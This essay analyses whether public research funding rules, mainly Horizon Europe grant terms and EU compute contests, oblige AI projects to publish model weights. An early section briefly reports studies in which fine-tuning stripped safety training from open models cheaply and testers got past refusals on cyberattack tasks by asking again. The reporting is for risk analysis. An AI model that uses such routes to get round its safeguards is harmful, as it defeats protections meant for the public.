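# Open-science conditions in public funding and the release of AI model weights

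## Model weights, open science and how public money reaches AI projects

Public research funders often require the projects they fund to share what they produce. The requirement applied first to journal articles, then to data, and some funders now extend it to software and models. For a project that produces an artificial intelligence model, sharing may mean publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A binding requirement of this kind, called an open-science mandate, is usually written into the paperwork before the project starts. A research group can therefore promise to publish a model before anyone has built it or measured its abilities.

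The promise usually does no harm, since most research models cannot do anything very dangerous. It is a problem for the models that can, because weights cannot be withdrawn once they are published.

### What weights are and what a holder can do with them

A language model consists of code and a very large file of numbers called weights. The code sets out which multiplications and additions to perform on an input, and the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. Finding the weights is the expensive part, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

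Someone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, offline, without the developer knowing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point to healthcare and finance as fields where this is useful, because confidential data never has to leave the building. The biggest models do need serious hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argue that misuse of the largest open models is for this reason mostly a matter of well-resourced actors. That is probably right for now, though anyone can rent machines in the cloud, and running costs are low. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put one long simulated cyberattack at roughly $46 with Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2, at the developer's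 advertised prices. The figure for the closed models it resembled in skill was $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. This lets a small team adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. It can also remove safeguards, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely through fine-tuning of their own, and more fine-tuning can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar attack. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a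 well-meaning user may weaken them by accident. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, though a developer can shut down such a service.

Since Llama 2's release in 2023, developers have worked on sturdier safeguards, with mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that deliberately corrupted versions of its open gpt-oss models did not reach its threshold for high capability. But AISI met almost no resistance when it tested recent open models on cyberattack tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

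Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise rate careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. It only works if a project plans for it before training begins, which in a grant-funded project means early in the grant, long before anyone discusses release.

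### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, it can no longer do any of this, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere.

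Licence terms alone do not prevent misuse of released model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, mentions the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited military use. A licence lets the developer sue violators, but only if it can identify them and reach them in court.

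Tse and colleagues describe release as irreversible, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Delay therefore has a value that it rarely has for a journal article, where the worst result of publishing too early is usually a correction.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, including for science. Companies that offer models only through their own servers regularly retire old versions, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this undermines reproducibility because researchers cannot rerun experiments on a retired model. Keeping control of the weights lets a company withdraw a dangerous model, but withdrawing any model can disrupt research that depends on it. Withheld weights can also leak or be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

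Researchers disagree about how much danger releasing a model's weights adds. The usual measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models or a web search. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, scams and disinformation, and found that most of the studies had not measured marginal risk clearly enough to draw a conclusion. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

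Both judgments concerned the models of 2024. By July 2026 the Singapore group put open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the upper figure weaker evidence because that figure comes from a small number of simulated networks. When the lag is short, an open model adds little to what closed models can already do, but it lacks their monitoring, and defenders have had only a few months to prepare. Bengio and colleagues also see a problem with judging each release by the risk it adds, because the releases in a series can each look acceptable compared with the one before and still add up to a large increase in risk.

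The same authors think the benefits of openly releasing models too weak to be dangerous may well outweigh the added risk. Few research grants come close to the cost of a leading model, so most publicly funded models are presumably in this group. But cost is an imperfect guide to risk, since a small model trained for one sensitive field could be more dangerous than a large general one.

### Degrees of access

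There are several levels of access between "open" and "closed" models. Bengio and colleagues list seven. The table below merges some of them and adds gated access, in which the developer gives weights only to applicants who identify themselves and accept conditions.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
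| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or a programming interface, sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | Monitor use, ban users, repair or withdraw the model |
| Gated access | Download the weights after approval | Turn down new applicants |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Issue a new version that users may ignore |
| Fully open | All of the above, and study or repeat the training with the published data and code | Issue a new version that users may ignore |

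Anthropic offers hosted access to Claude 4, while DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. Many models advertised as "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers keep the training data and code private. The BigScience collaboration released BLOOM's weights, data and code, but the model's licence restricts some uses, so it falls just short of fully open.

The important distinction is between hosted access, where the developer can still reverse its decision, and gated access, where control depends on the good behaviour of everyone who holds a copy. Meta at first restricted who could have its original LLaMA model, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release, in March 2023, as proof of how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Gating still slows the spread of the model and leaves a record of who received it. Developers can also widen access in steps, with checks between them,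 which is called staged release.

### Open science and its reasons

Open science is an approach to research that favours sharing knowledge, results and tools as early and as widely as possible. This is roughly the definition in *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a guide from the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which runs much of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. The guide also gives the motto of European policy, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

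The open-science movement began with open access to papers, as a remedy for universities paying researchers to write articles and then paying publishers for the right to read them. It then extended to data. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Access to Research Data from Public Funding* (2006) was the first internationally agreed set of principles for sharing such data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised it in January 2021 because a dataset is often useless without the code and models that go with it. The revision added "other research-relevant digital objects", meaning metadata, algorithms, workflows, software and models from research paid for wholly or in part by public funds. This wording covers both models that help somebody read a dataset and models that are a project's main product, with abilities of their own, though the two are rather different.

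An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it still influences policy. In a 2017 survey, the original text was reported to be an important or highly important influence on 47 per cent of recent national open-data initiatives.

Three reasons for openness recur in these documents. The first is reproducibility, which requires more than weights. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that researchers must also see the training data to find out whether a model amplifies the biases in it. Tse and colleagues generally favor openness but concede that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training. Requiring the release of weights but not data would therefore improve reproducibility less than it might appear.

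Reuse is the better argument for releasing model weights, because training a model costs much more than copying one, and a published model spares the next group that expense. *Open Science in Horizon Europe*, a presentation by a European Commission official (Bottaro, 2021), lists efficiency among the main reasons for the open-science policy, along with creativity and public trust in science.

Another argument for access is the taxpayer's claim, which the OECD describes as a return on public investment. This claim alone does not settle who should have access, since taxpayers in one country might be content with a model that only their own hospitals and companies could use. But the OECD recommends free access over the internet, without discrimination by the user's location or nationality. For model weights, this means giving everyone permanent access.

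The same text allows for restrictions. It names national security, privacy and intellectual property among the interests that governments should protect, and where full openness is impossible it suggests more limited forms, such as access for certified users inside a secure environment. This seems to have been written with sensitive data such as medical records in mind. Leaked medical records, like released model weights, cannot be recalled, so open-science policy has faced irreversible disclosure before. But researchers know from the start that they will be handling medical records, while they may not know what a model can do until after they have trained it.

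### How public money reaches a model

Public money can reach an AI project in several legal forms, and the form affects what the funder can demand. The European Union's Financial Regulation, which governs spending from the EU budget, defines a grant as "a financial contribution by way of donation". Whoever signs the grant agreement is a beneficiary. Because the funder receives no goods in return, it has to set conditions if it wants a say over the results.

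A prize is awarded after a contest, when the work may already exist, so it makes sense to put any requirement about weights in the contest rules. The regulation now allows prizes other than money, which could apparently include computing time.

Procurement works differently because the public body is a customer buying a service or a product. Procurement does not in itself imply publication, and the contract can settle who gets the weights. A ministry could, for example, buy a model and keep it to itself.

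A compute allocation is an award of time on a public supercomputer, given instead of money or alongside it. For a group that trains large models, this can be worth more than a grant, and whoever awards the time sets the terms. A university or public laboratory may also build a model with its own institutional budget and salaried staff. There may then be no call for proposals or grant agreement for the model, in which case the institution's own policy on sharing applies.

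A single model can draw on several sources of public funding at once. Suppose a university pays the researchers, a grant pays for the data work and a supercomputing centre provides the training run. If only one of the three requires open weights, the weights still become public despite the more cautious terms of the other two, unless one of those forbids release.

### The layers of rules that bind a grant

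Grants have the most developed open-science rules, and Horizon Europe is one example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sits above the programme's other rules. It establishes the programme, sets its rules for participation and dissemination, and can be changed only by new legislation.

A call is the text that announces a particular funding competition. It ranks below the law but can add to the general rules, so two projects under the same programme can have quite different duties. The *Open Science Horizon Europe quick guide* (2022) gives the example of extra requirements on public health grounds and advises applicants to check each call thoroughly.

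The beneficiary then signs the grant agreement, which contains the programme's standard terms and any that the call has added. Its duties are strictest for papers. An OECD summary of the Horizon Europe rules lists firm requirements for publications but mentions only recommendations for digital outputs other than publications and data, so the duties that apply to a set of weights depend largely on which category it falls under.

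The lowest layer is the data management plan, in which the project states which data it will share, when, and why any will stay closed. Masaryk University's *Horizon Europe*, an advice page for the university's researchers, says that every project must produce a first version within six months of starting and update it regularly. This is the only layer that the project writes for itself and can revise as it learns more.

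Applicants also describe their open-science practices in the proposal, and evaluators take them into account, which gives groups competing for money a reason to promise generously. The call, the proposal, the grant signature and probably the first data management plan all come before the model has finished training, and so before anyone reliably knows what it can do.

After the funding agreement is signed but before the model weights are released, a member of the project may conclude that the weights should stay private. It is often unclear who may decide this, since the research group, its partners, the funder and the supercomputing centre could each have a say. What grounds would entitle them to withhold the weights, and how late can they invoke those grounds?

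## Whether the general duty to share research results covers model weights

A funded group needs a ground for withholding model weights only if something obliges it to publish them. Horizon Europe's standard terms generally do not, although the programme heavily promotes open science. Beneficiaries must publish their papers and, by default, their data. For a model, they must mostly disclose that it exists, describe it, and let others check their published claims about it. The exception is a clause for public emergencies, which can apply to the weights themselves. A project can also commit to more than the standard terms require, sometimes without noticing.

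The terms are in the 1 June 2026 version of the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe. Its main articles cover open science in a few lines and leave the detail to Annex 5, which contains the programme-specific rules. The version history lists no substantive change to the open-science clauses since April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so whoever wrote them was probably not thinking about large language models.

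### Results and research outputs

Article 16.2 defines "results" as "any tangible or intangible effect of the action" (the funded project), such as data, know-how or information, in any form. This plainly includes the weights a project trains, along with its failed training runs and whatever the researchers learned from them. Because the definition is so wide, a duty that applies to all results can hardly mean handing over every one of them in full.

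The beneficiaries who generate a result own it, not the funder. If several partners produce a result and their contributions cannot be separated, they own it jointly. This must be common for models, because no one can tell which weights came from one partner's data. Unless the partners agree otherwise, each joint owner may license the result to outsiders after giving the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation. Such a licence cannot include a right to sub-license, and an open release lets every recipient pass the model on, so one partner probably cannot publish jointly owned weights alone.

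Annex 5 adds a narrower term, "research outputs", for results to which a project can give access. These are publications, data, and "other engineered results and processes such as software, algorithms, protocols, models" and a few more.

Annex 5 does not define "models", but the word most likely includes trained weights. Nobody can use a language model without its weights, the annex's list is open-ended, and a trained network is a clear example of an "engineered result". A group could still argue that it has given access to its model by publishing the code and a description of the architecture. Scientists have long used "model" for things like climate simulations and the equations that describe an epidemic, and someone who has those equations has most of the model. In a neural network, however, the equations take much less work to produce than the weights.

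The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), the official user guide to EU grant contracts, does not settle whether the general duty covers model weights. It repeats the list almost unchanged, and its comments on open science never mention trained networks. For most purposes this gap matters less because the strict duties apply to papers and data.

### What each duty requires

| Duty | What it applies to | What a project must do about its weights |
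|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | All results | Make the work public in some form, such as a paper about the model |
| Open access to papers | Peer-reviewed publications | Nothing |
| Open access to data | Digital research data generated in the project | Nothing, unless the weights count as data |
| Information for validation | Anything needed to check a paper or reuse data | Describe the model and how to get access to it |
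| Access for validation | Data or other results needed to check a paper | Let others check the model, under confidentiality if necessary |
| Public emergency | Any research output, if the funder requests it | Publish the weights, or license them to those who need them |

The duty to disseminate has the widest scope. A project must disseminate its results publicly "as soon as feasible", unless intellectual property, security or similar concerns prevent this. Under the European Commission's annotations, beneficiaries may choose the format, and the standard forms given are a website, a conference talk and a peer-reviewed paper. A paper describing a model therefore seems to satisfy the duty, even if the weights are not released.

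Other provisions of Annex 5 weigh against a stricter reading, under which beneficiaries would have to publish the weights themselves. That reading relies on the same annotations, which explain "disseminate" as making the results public. If the result is a file of weights, this could mean publishing the file. But Annex 5 has a separate clause on open access to data, which would be pointless if the duty to disseminate already put every dataset online. It also obliges beneficiaries to try to exploit their results for up to four years after the project and lets them sell exclusive licences, which nobody would buy for weights that the seller had to give to everyone.

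Under the clause on papers, the project must deposit each peer-reviewed paper in a trusted repository and make it openly available immediately, normally under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which allows any reuse with credit. The clause does not cover model weights because they are not peer-reviewed manuscripts.

An attached requirement does concern models. Through the repository, the project must give information about any output that a reader would need to validate the paper's conclusions. According to the annotations, this means a detailed description, how to access the output, any dependence on commercial products, the version, and "potential parameters". Because the list is about describing an output, "parameters" surely means settings, although machine-learning researchers also use the word for weights, and a very literal reader could find a duty to publish them here.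 The annotations also recommend open access to the output itself, which would make little sense if the clause already required it.

The duty to give access for validation goes further. Under the European Commission's model agreement, beneficiaries must give "digital or physical" access to the results needed to check a paper, but only where the call conditions add this duty. The General Annexes to the 2026–2027 work programme, in a copy dated May 2026 on the site of the news service Science Business, apply it to every grant under that programme. Bottaro (2022) had already listed it as mandatory in slides on the programme's rules, and REA's guide distinguishes it from the duty to give information.

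The clause does not specify who may ask for access, how long it lasts, or what form it takes. The annotations suggest agreements with confidentiality provisions, so a project can apparently choose whom it deals with and on what terms. How much access a checker needs depends on the claim. If a paper reports benchmark scores, hosted access is enough to run the benchmark again. If it reports something about the model's internal workings, the checker probably needs the weights, though "physical" access suggests that they could work on site, on the project's own machines. The duty may therefore require a project to give an outsider a copy of the weights in some cases, but it does not make them public.

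Other terms let organisations get copies of unpublished results. Project partners can request each other's results, free of charge if they need them for their own project tasks. EU institutions can have royalty-free access for making and monitoring policy, as long as the use is non-commercial and non-competitive. Each extra organisation with a copy makes a leak somewhat more likely, but these are ordinary arrangements between named organisations.

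Submitting the weights file to the funder as a deliverable, a product the project has promised to hand in, carries a less obvious risk. Article 16.3 gives the funder an irrevocable licence to use the material it receives for information and publicity, including by posting it online as a downloadable file. The Commission seems very unlikely to publicise a project this way, but a group with doubts about its model would be wise to mark the file as sensitive in writing, which brings it under the confidentiality rules, or to submit a report about the model instead.

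### The emergency clause

In a public emergency, the funder can request that beneficiaries immediately deposit "any research output" in a repository and make it openly available under CC BY or an equivalent licence. The General Annexes also apply this clause to all grants under the 2026–2027 programme, and the duty lasts up to four years after a project ends.

The meaning of "models" matters here because, if the word includes trained weights, the funder already has a contractual right to demand their publication. If it covers only code and equations, the funder has no such right over the weights, unless they count as data or fall within the open-ended list introduced by "such as". As argued above, the more natural reading is that "models" includes weights.

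Beneficiaries whose legitimate interests would suffer may instead grant licences, on fair and reasonable conditions, to organisations that need the output to deal with the emergency and commit to using it quickly and broadly. For weights this is much safer, since the project then knows who the users are and might be able to serve them through hosted access.

The most obvious emergency is an epidemic, when a model trained on the biology of viruses could be both unusually useful and unusually sensitive. A model published under an open licence would remain public after the emergency ended. The annotations soften "immediately" to "as soon as feasible", taking into account the urgency and the public good. This may leave a little time for testing, though the clause doesn't require any.

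### Whether weights count as research data

If weights are data, the data clause applies, and the project must deposit them in a trusted repository and provide open access by default, within the deadlines set in its data management plan. The project must justify any exception in that plan. The licence must be CC BY, a public-domain dedication or something with equivalent rights. A licence like BLOOM's, which forbids certain uses, would not meet that standard, and neither would gated access, unless the project can rely on an exception.

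The model agreement covers "digital research data generated in the action" and does not define data further. Weights are digital and numerical, and the project generates them. The annotations add that generated data includes reused data that has been "processed or modified in a systematic or methodical way". Training processes text systematically, so on a literal reading the resulting weights would be data.

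The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. Annex 5 lists data first and then "other" engineered results, which include models. The European Commission's annotations give models, software and workflows as examples of "research outputs other than publications and research data", and only recommend for these what the data clause requires. REA likewise counts two mandatory open-science practices, open papers and open data, and its quick guide lists open access to models among the recommended ones. If processing data always produced more data, nearly all software output would fall under the data clause, and the separate recommendation would have nothing left to cover.

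Weights are normally not data under Horizon Europe, except in research that studies the models themselves. Suppose a group trains a thousand small networks to find out how the order of training examples affects what they learn. The weights are the group's observations, much as blood samples are for a medical team, so it would be odd not to call them data. Such networks are usually tiny and harmless, so the exception raises few concerns.

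If a project lists its weights as a dataset in its data management plan, the funder could also reasonably apply its rules on data to them. The plan is supposed to cover data but may describe other outputs as well, and researchers who upload everything to the same repository may not distinguish between the two.

The OECD's 2021 recommendation draws the same line more clearly. It defines research data as "factual records", such as scores, texts, images and sounds, that researchers use as primary sources and generally accept as necessary to validate findings. Weights may well be necessary to validate a finding, but they are a poor fit for "factual records" because a weight is a value produced by training, not a record of an observation. Models belong to the "other research-relevant digital objects" that the OECD added in 2021. The recommendation defines algorithms, code, software and workflows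 in some detail but does not define models.

This would seem to put weights in the same position as under Horizon Europe, but the OECD recommends open access by default to both categories. Its non-binding recommendation therefore goes further towards openness about models than the contract that European beneficiaries sign.

The OECD seems to have had supporting tools in mind, because its recommendation to keep such tools usable as free and open-source software lists algorithms, code, software and workflows, but not models. It also accepts that researchers may need "a reasonable limited period of exclusive use", for example to finish an analysis, under rules that funders set. A funder could presumably allow time for safety testing in the same way, though the OECD does not give that example.

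The main US rules define data similarly. In August 2022 the White House told federal agencies to make the papers they fund, and the data behind them, free to the public without delay. Its memo defines scientific data as recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate research findings. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted nearly the same definition in the data-sharing policy that took effect in January 2023. Neither definition mentions models. The word "replicate" gives some support for including weights, since repeating a large training run is often unaffordable, but the weights would still have to count as factual material.

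The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic fields in the United States, has a broader sharing policy. It expects grantees to share primary data, samples and "other supporting materials" within a reasonable time, and it encourages them to share software. An NSF programme officer could count weights as supporting material more easily than an NIH officer could count them as data. In practice, whether a project must share its weights depends largely on what it wrote in its data management plan and on what is normal in its field. American grantees are thus in roughly the same position as European ones, since the general rules do not clearly require open weights but a project's own plan may.

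### Promises in the proposal

For an ordinary Horizon Europe project, the strongest duty to publish weights probably comes from its own application. Under the General Annexes, the "Excellence" criterion for research and innovation projects covers the quality of open-science practices, including how applicants will share their outputs. Evaluators mark each of three criteria out of five, and a proposal needs at least three on each and ten in total. They do not mark the individual aspects of a criterion, so a cautious plan for the weights might not affect the score at all, or might lower it by half a point, which can decide who gets funded in a tight competition.

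If the proposal wins, the description of the project becomes Annex 1 of the grant agreement, and the beneficiaries agree to carry out the work in accordance with the whole agreement. A sentence such as "we will release all models under an open licence" therefore makes a recommended practice part of the contract, even though neither the standard terms nor the call required it.

Calls can do the same thing from the funder's side, and some name model weights outright.

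### What a breach costs

Article 17.5 allows the funder to reduce the grant of a beneficiary that breaches its dissemination and open-science duties. Under Article 28, the breach must be serious, and examples include failing to comply with the call conditions, failing to provide required information and carrying out the project improperly. There is no fixed rate, but the reduction must be proportionate to the seriousness and duration of the breach. The funder applies it as a percentage of the EU contribution it has accepted for that beneficiary. If a university's accepted contribution was €2 million and the funder settled on 5 per cent, the university would lose €100,000.

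The funder has to announce the reduction and give its reasons, and the beneficiary then has 30 days to respond. The reduction can come after the final payment, in which case the university has to pay money back. In more serious cases the funder can suspend payments or terminate the grant. Recurrent breaches can also affect a beneficiary's other EU grants, which may worry a large university more than losing part of one grant.

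These measures put pressure on a beneficiary to publish the weights but do not themselves release them. A group that believes its model is dangerous can refuse to publish, argue its case and, if it loses, pay. It can still publish later, and because duration counts, doing so sooner should make the reduction smaller. This is an unattractive choice for a university department on a tight budget, but the loss is limited and financial.

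### Papers without weights, checkpoints and fine-tuned models

A consortium that publishes a paper on a new medical language model can meet the standard terms while keeping the weights on its own servers. It must open the paper to all readers and describe the model in the repository, including the version it tested and how others can get access. The model's test answers and scores are data in the ordinary sense, so the consortium should deposit them by the time the paper appears and open them unless an exception applies. If the grant falls under the 2026–2027 programme, the consortium must also let others check the paper's conclusions, as far as its legitimate interests allow. Its position would be harder to defend if it refused every request to check the model and gave no reason.

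Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save during training, partly to protect against crashes. A long run can produce hundreds. They are also results under Article 16.2, but a description of the training run should satisfy the duty to disseminate. The requirement to give access for validation would cover them only if a paper's conclusions depend on them, as in a study of when an ability appears during training.

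If a funder treated checkpoints as data, the effects would be much worse than if it treated only the final model as data. The annotations include raw data "to the extent technically feasible" and call for deposit as soon as possible after the data exist or have gone through quality control. A project might then have to deposit checkpoints while the final model was still in training and untested. The annotations state that deposit does not by itself mean open access, but open access is the default that follows. A late checkpoint can do nearly everything the final model can, and it may lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, which developers usually add at the end. Withholding the finished model would therefore make little sense as a precaution if late checkpoints were published. The OECD's definition of data does exclude "preliminary analyses", which gives some support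 for leaving unfinished models out.

The hardest case is a model that a project has fine-tuned from somebody else's. The grant agreement separates results from "background", which means data, know-how or information that a beneficiary held before joining the grant and that the project needs. If a university already had a copy of an open-weight model, that copy is background, and the funder's rules on results do not apply to it. The fine-tuned version is a result, even though its weights are mostly the other developer's work, perhaps with very small changes.

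As long as models are not classed as data, the standard terms do not require the project to publish the fine-tuned weights. If weights were data, the annotation about reused data would put even a light adaptation of an existing model under open access by default, because a fine-tuned model is something the project has reused and modified in a systematic way.

Problems are more likely where the project has promised to release its model. The original developer's licence may forbid passing on altered copies or attach conditions to them. The European Commission's model agreement requires the beneficiary to ensure that third-party rights in its background do not stop it from meeting its obligations, so discovering the licence terms after training would be a weak excuse. Sometimes the project can publish only its own changes, in a separate file that users combine with the original. This respects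 the original developer's control over its weights, but if anyone can download the original, it is in effect a full release.

A few calls restrict foreign control for strategic reasons and have even stricter rules. Under such a call, a project may not use background that a company from a non-eligible country has restricted in ways that would limit the exploitation of the results, unless the funder agrees. Depending on the licence and the list of eligible countries, this could prevent projects from building on some American or Chinese models.

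Some projects never hold the weights. If a group fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's paid service, the altered weights stay on the company's servers. Annex 5 defines research outputs as results to which access "can be given", and this group can give access to its training examples, code and test scores, but not to the model. If it promised to publish the model, it could never have kept that promise.

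## Funding calls and compute awards that require open weights

In 2024 the European Union ran two competitions for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. One was a Horizon Europe call for models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The Slovenian government advised applicants to follow the programme's open-science guidelines, but this adds little to the standard terms, which generally let a project withhold its weights. The other call, under a different programme, listed "model weights" among the project's required deliverables, so the winner has to provide them to someone.

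Funding calls that require open weights have become fairly common where governments pay for large models. They differ considerably in who may obtain the weights and what happens if the developer changes its mind about releasing them.

### The 2024 call for a European open-source model

The second call, described in the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), included the topic DIGITAL-2024-AI-06-FINETUNE, which offered up to €25 million to scale up an existing European language model that companies could then fine-tune. OpenEuroLLM, the consortium behind the Prelude 9B model, won the grant. The grant came from the Digital Europe Programme, which mainly pays for putting digital technology to use, so Horizon Europe's open-science terms did not apply. The Commission wanted an open model for industrial reasons, chiefly to help smaller European companies and to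 make Europe less dependent on foreign developers.

The duty to share the weights becomes part of the contract in several steps. Applicants accept the call conditions when they submit a proposal. The call provides for release "under an open licence" and lists anonymised training datasets, algorithms and model weights as deliverables. Evaluators then award up to five of the fifteen points for impact, which includes how far the project will achieve those deliverables. A proposal that kept the weights private would score badly on impact, and any mark below three means rejection. Finally, the winner's deliverables go into Annex 1 of the grant agreement.

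The document's summary of legal terms lists "No" for "additional dissemination obligations". The duty to share the model is part of the work itself, so a lawyer who read only the dissemination clauses would miss it.

The call also limits access to the model. Because of "security concerns", a European entity that no foreign country controls is to license it to "European actors meeting the necessary conditions". This describes gated access, which is hard to reconcile with an open licence, because open licences normally let anyone use the work and pass it on. Letting the first European recipient pass on the weights would make the restriction almost useless, but forbidding it would mean the licence isn't open in the usual sense. The version on the EU's funding portal, copied in Ideal-ist's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, omits the words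 about necessary conditions but keeps the restriction to European actors.

The concern seems to be foreign control, since the passage deals with who owns the licensor and not with what the model can do. A consortium worried about misuse could still rely on the passage to give the weights only to vetted European applicants, and could plausibly argue that it had complied with the call.

Other security terms in the call limit transfers and licensing and require the project to exploit its results first in eligible countries. The limits seem aimed at exclusive licences and changes of ownership, so an ordinary open licence is probably compatible with them. The first-exploitation requirement is harder to reconcile with open release, because people anywhere could download the model on the same day as users in Europe.

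Safety appears in the call mainly as something to measure. The Commission asks for "appropriate testing procedures" and makes validation of the model's safety one of seven performance indicators, alongside others such as the size of the training datasets. It does not set a pass mark, name an evaluator or make release depend on the result. The indicator refers to the "deployable model", so a consortium whose model failed its tests could argue that the model was not deployable and that the duty to deploy it had never begun. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the word "deployable", and the list of deliverables includes "model weights" without that qualifier.

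If the consortium refused to share the weights, the Commission could reduce the grant. As under Horizon Europe, there is no fixed penalty for a breach, but withholding the weights would presumably be treated as far more serious here than in a project where the model is a by-product, since the grant exists to make this model available. The Commission normally pays about 80 per cent of the grant in advance, so the consortium could have to repay money after a large reduction. The grant also covers only half of a beneficiary's eligible costs, or three quarters for a small or medium-sized company, and the members would already have paid the rest from other funds.

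### The Large AI Grand Challenge

The Large AI Grand Challenge gave its winners much more freedom. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, launched the contest in November 2023 with the Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's shared public supercomputers. According to *“Large AI Grand Challenge” Apply now!*, an announcement by the Italian computing centre Cineca, only small and medium-sized companies in the EU could enter, and their projects had to "focus exclusively on civil applications".

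AI-BOOST reported 94 complete applications in its *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the Commission's research website. The four winners, Lingua Custodia, Textgain, Unbabel and Tilde, equally split €1 million and 8 million hours of processor time on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers. Even at €1 an hour, the computing would be worth eight times the cash. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, later received funding and 800,000 hours on another machine.

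Each company had twelve months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the companies then had to either make their models public, under an "open-source licence for non-commercial use", or publish what they had learned from the research. LUMI stated the same terms less firmly, writing that the winners "are expected to" do one or the other.

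The phrase "open-source licence for non-commercial use" contradicts the usual definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude business users. In practice, it means open weights with a restriction that protects the developer's sales.

The second option matters more for withholding, because a winner could publish a paper and keep the weights without giving a reason. Textgain, for instance, analyzes hate speech, and a model trained on a great deal of hate speech might also be good at writing it. After testing the model, Textgain could have decided to publish only a paper, without getting the Commission's permission or proving that the model was dangerous.

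This freedom was probably meant to attract start-ups, which need something to sell, but it also lets companies withhold weights for purely commercial reasons. It does not prevent careless releases either, since the published terms include no safety test for companies that choose to release their weights. But it does let developers see the finished model before deciding whether to release it.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

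On 13 February 2026, AI-BOOST and its partners launched a much larger contest that required publishing the weights, which had been optional in the earlier contest. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the technical requirements, which include at least 400 billion parameters and compliance with "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)". The minimum size was thirteen times that of the earlier contest.

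The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists commitments to open science and to "broad community access to resulting models" among the eligibility criteria, so a company could not enter first and negotiate them later. Applicants also needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, and a private company under EU control had to lead each bid.

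The prize was up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. EuroHPC JU (2026) did not mention publication when it announced the award. The duty to publish the weights seems to come from the contest rules, not from using a public supercomputer, since the winners of the earlier challenge also trained on EuroHPC machines and did not have to publish their weights.

The organisers described the duty differently. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission "expected" the contest to deliver open models for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. That wording alone might allow a service that European users could reach through an interface, but Cineca's announcement specifies open weights. Cineca is a member of AI-BOOST, so its wording is some evidence of what the contest required, although the announcement directs applicants to a separate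 guide for the full rules. The announcement itself names no licence and sets no date for publishing the model.

The closest condition to a safety requirement is compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which has its own duties for the largest models. Cineca lists the Act and open science together as requirements for the model, but describes no test that the model must pass before its weights are published.

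The European Commission announced on 19 June that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission promises an "openly available" open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, went further, promising a fully open-source and reproducible model that companies and governments could run on their own hardware at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Reuters, 25 June).

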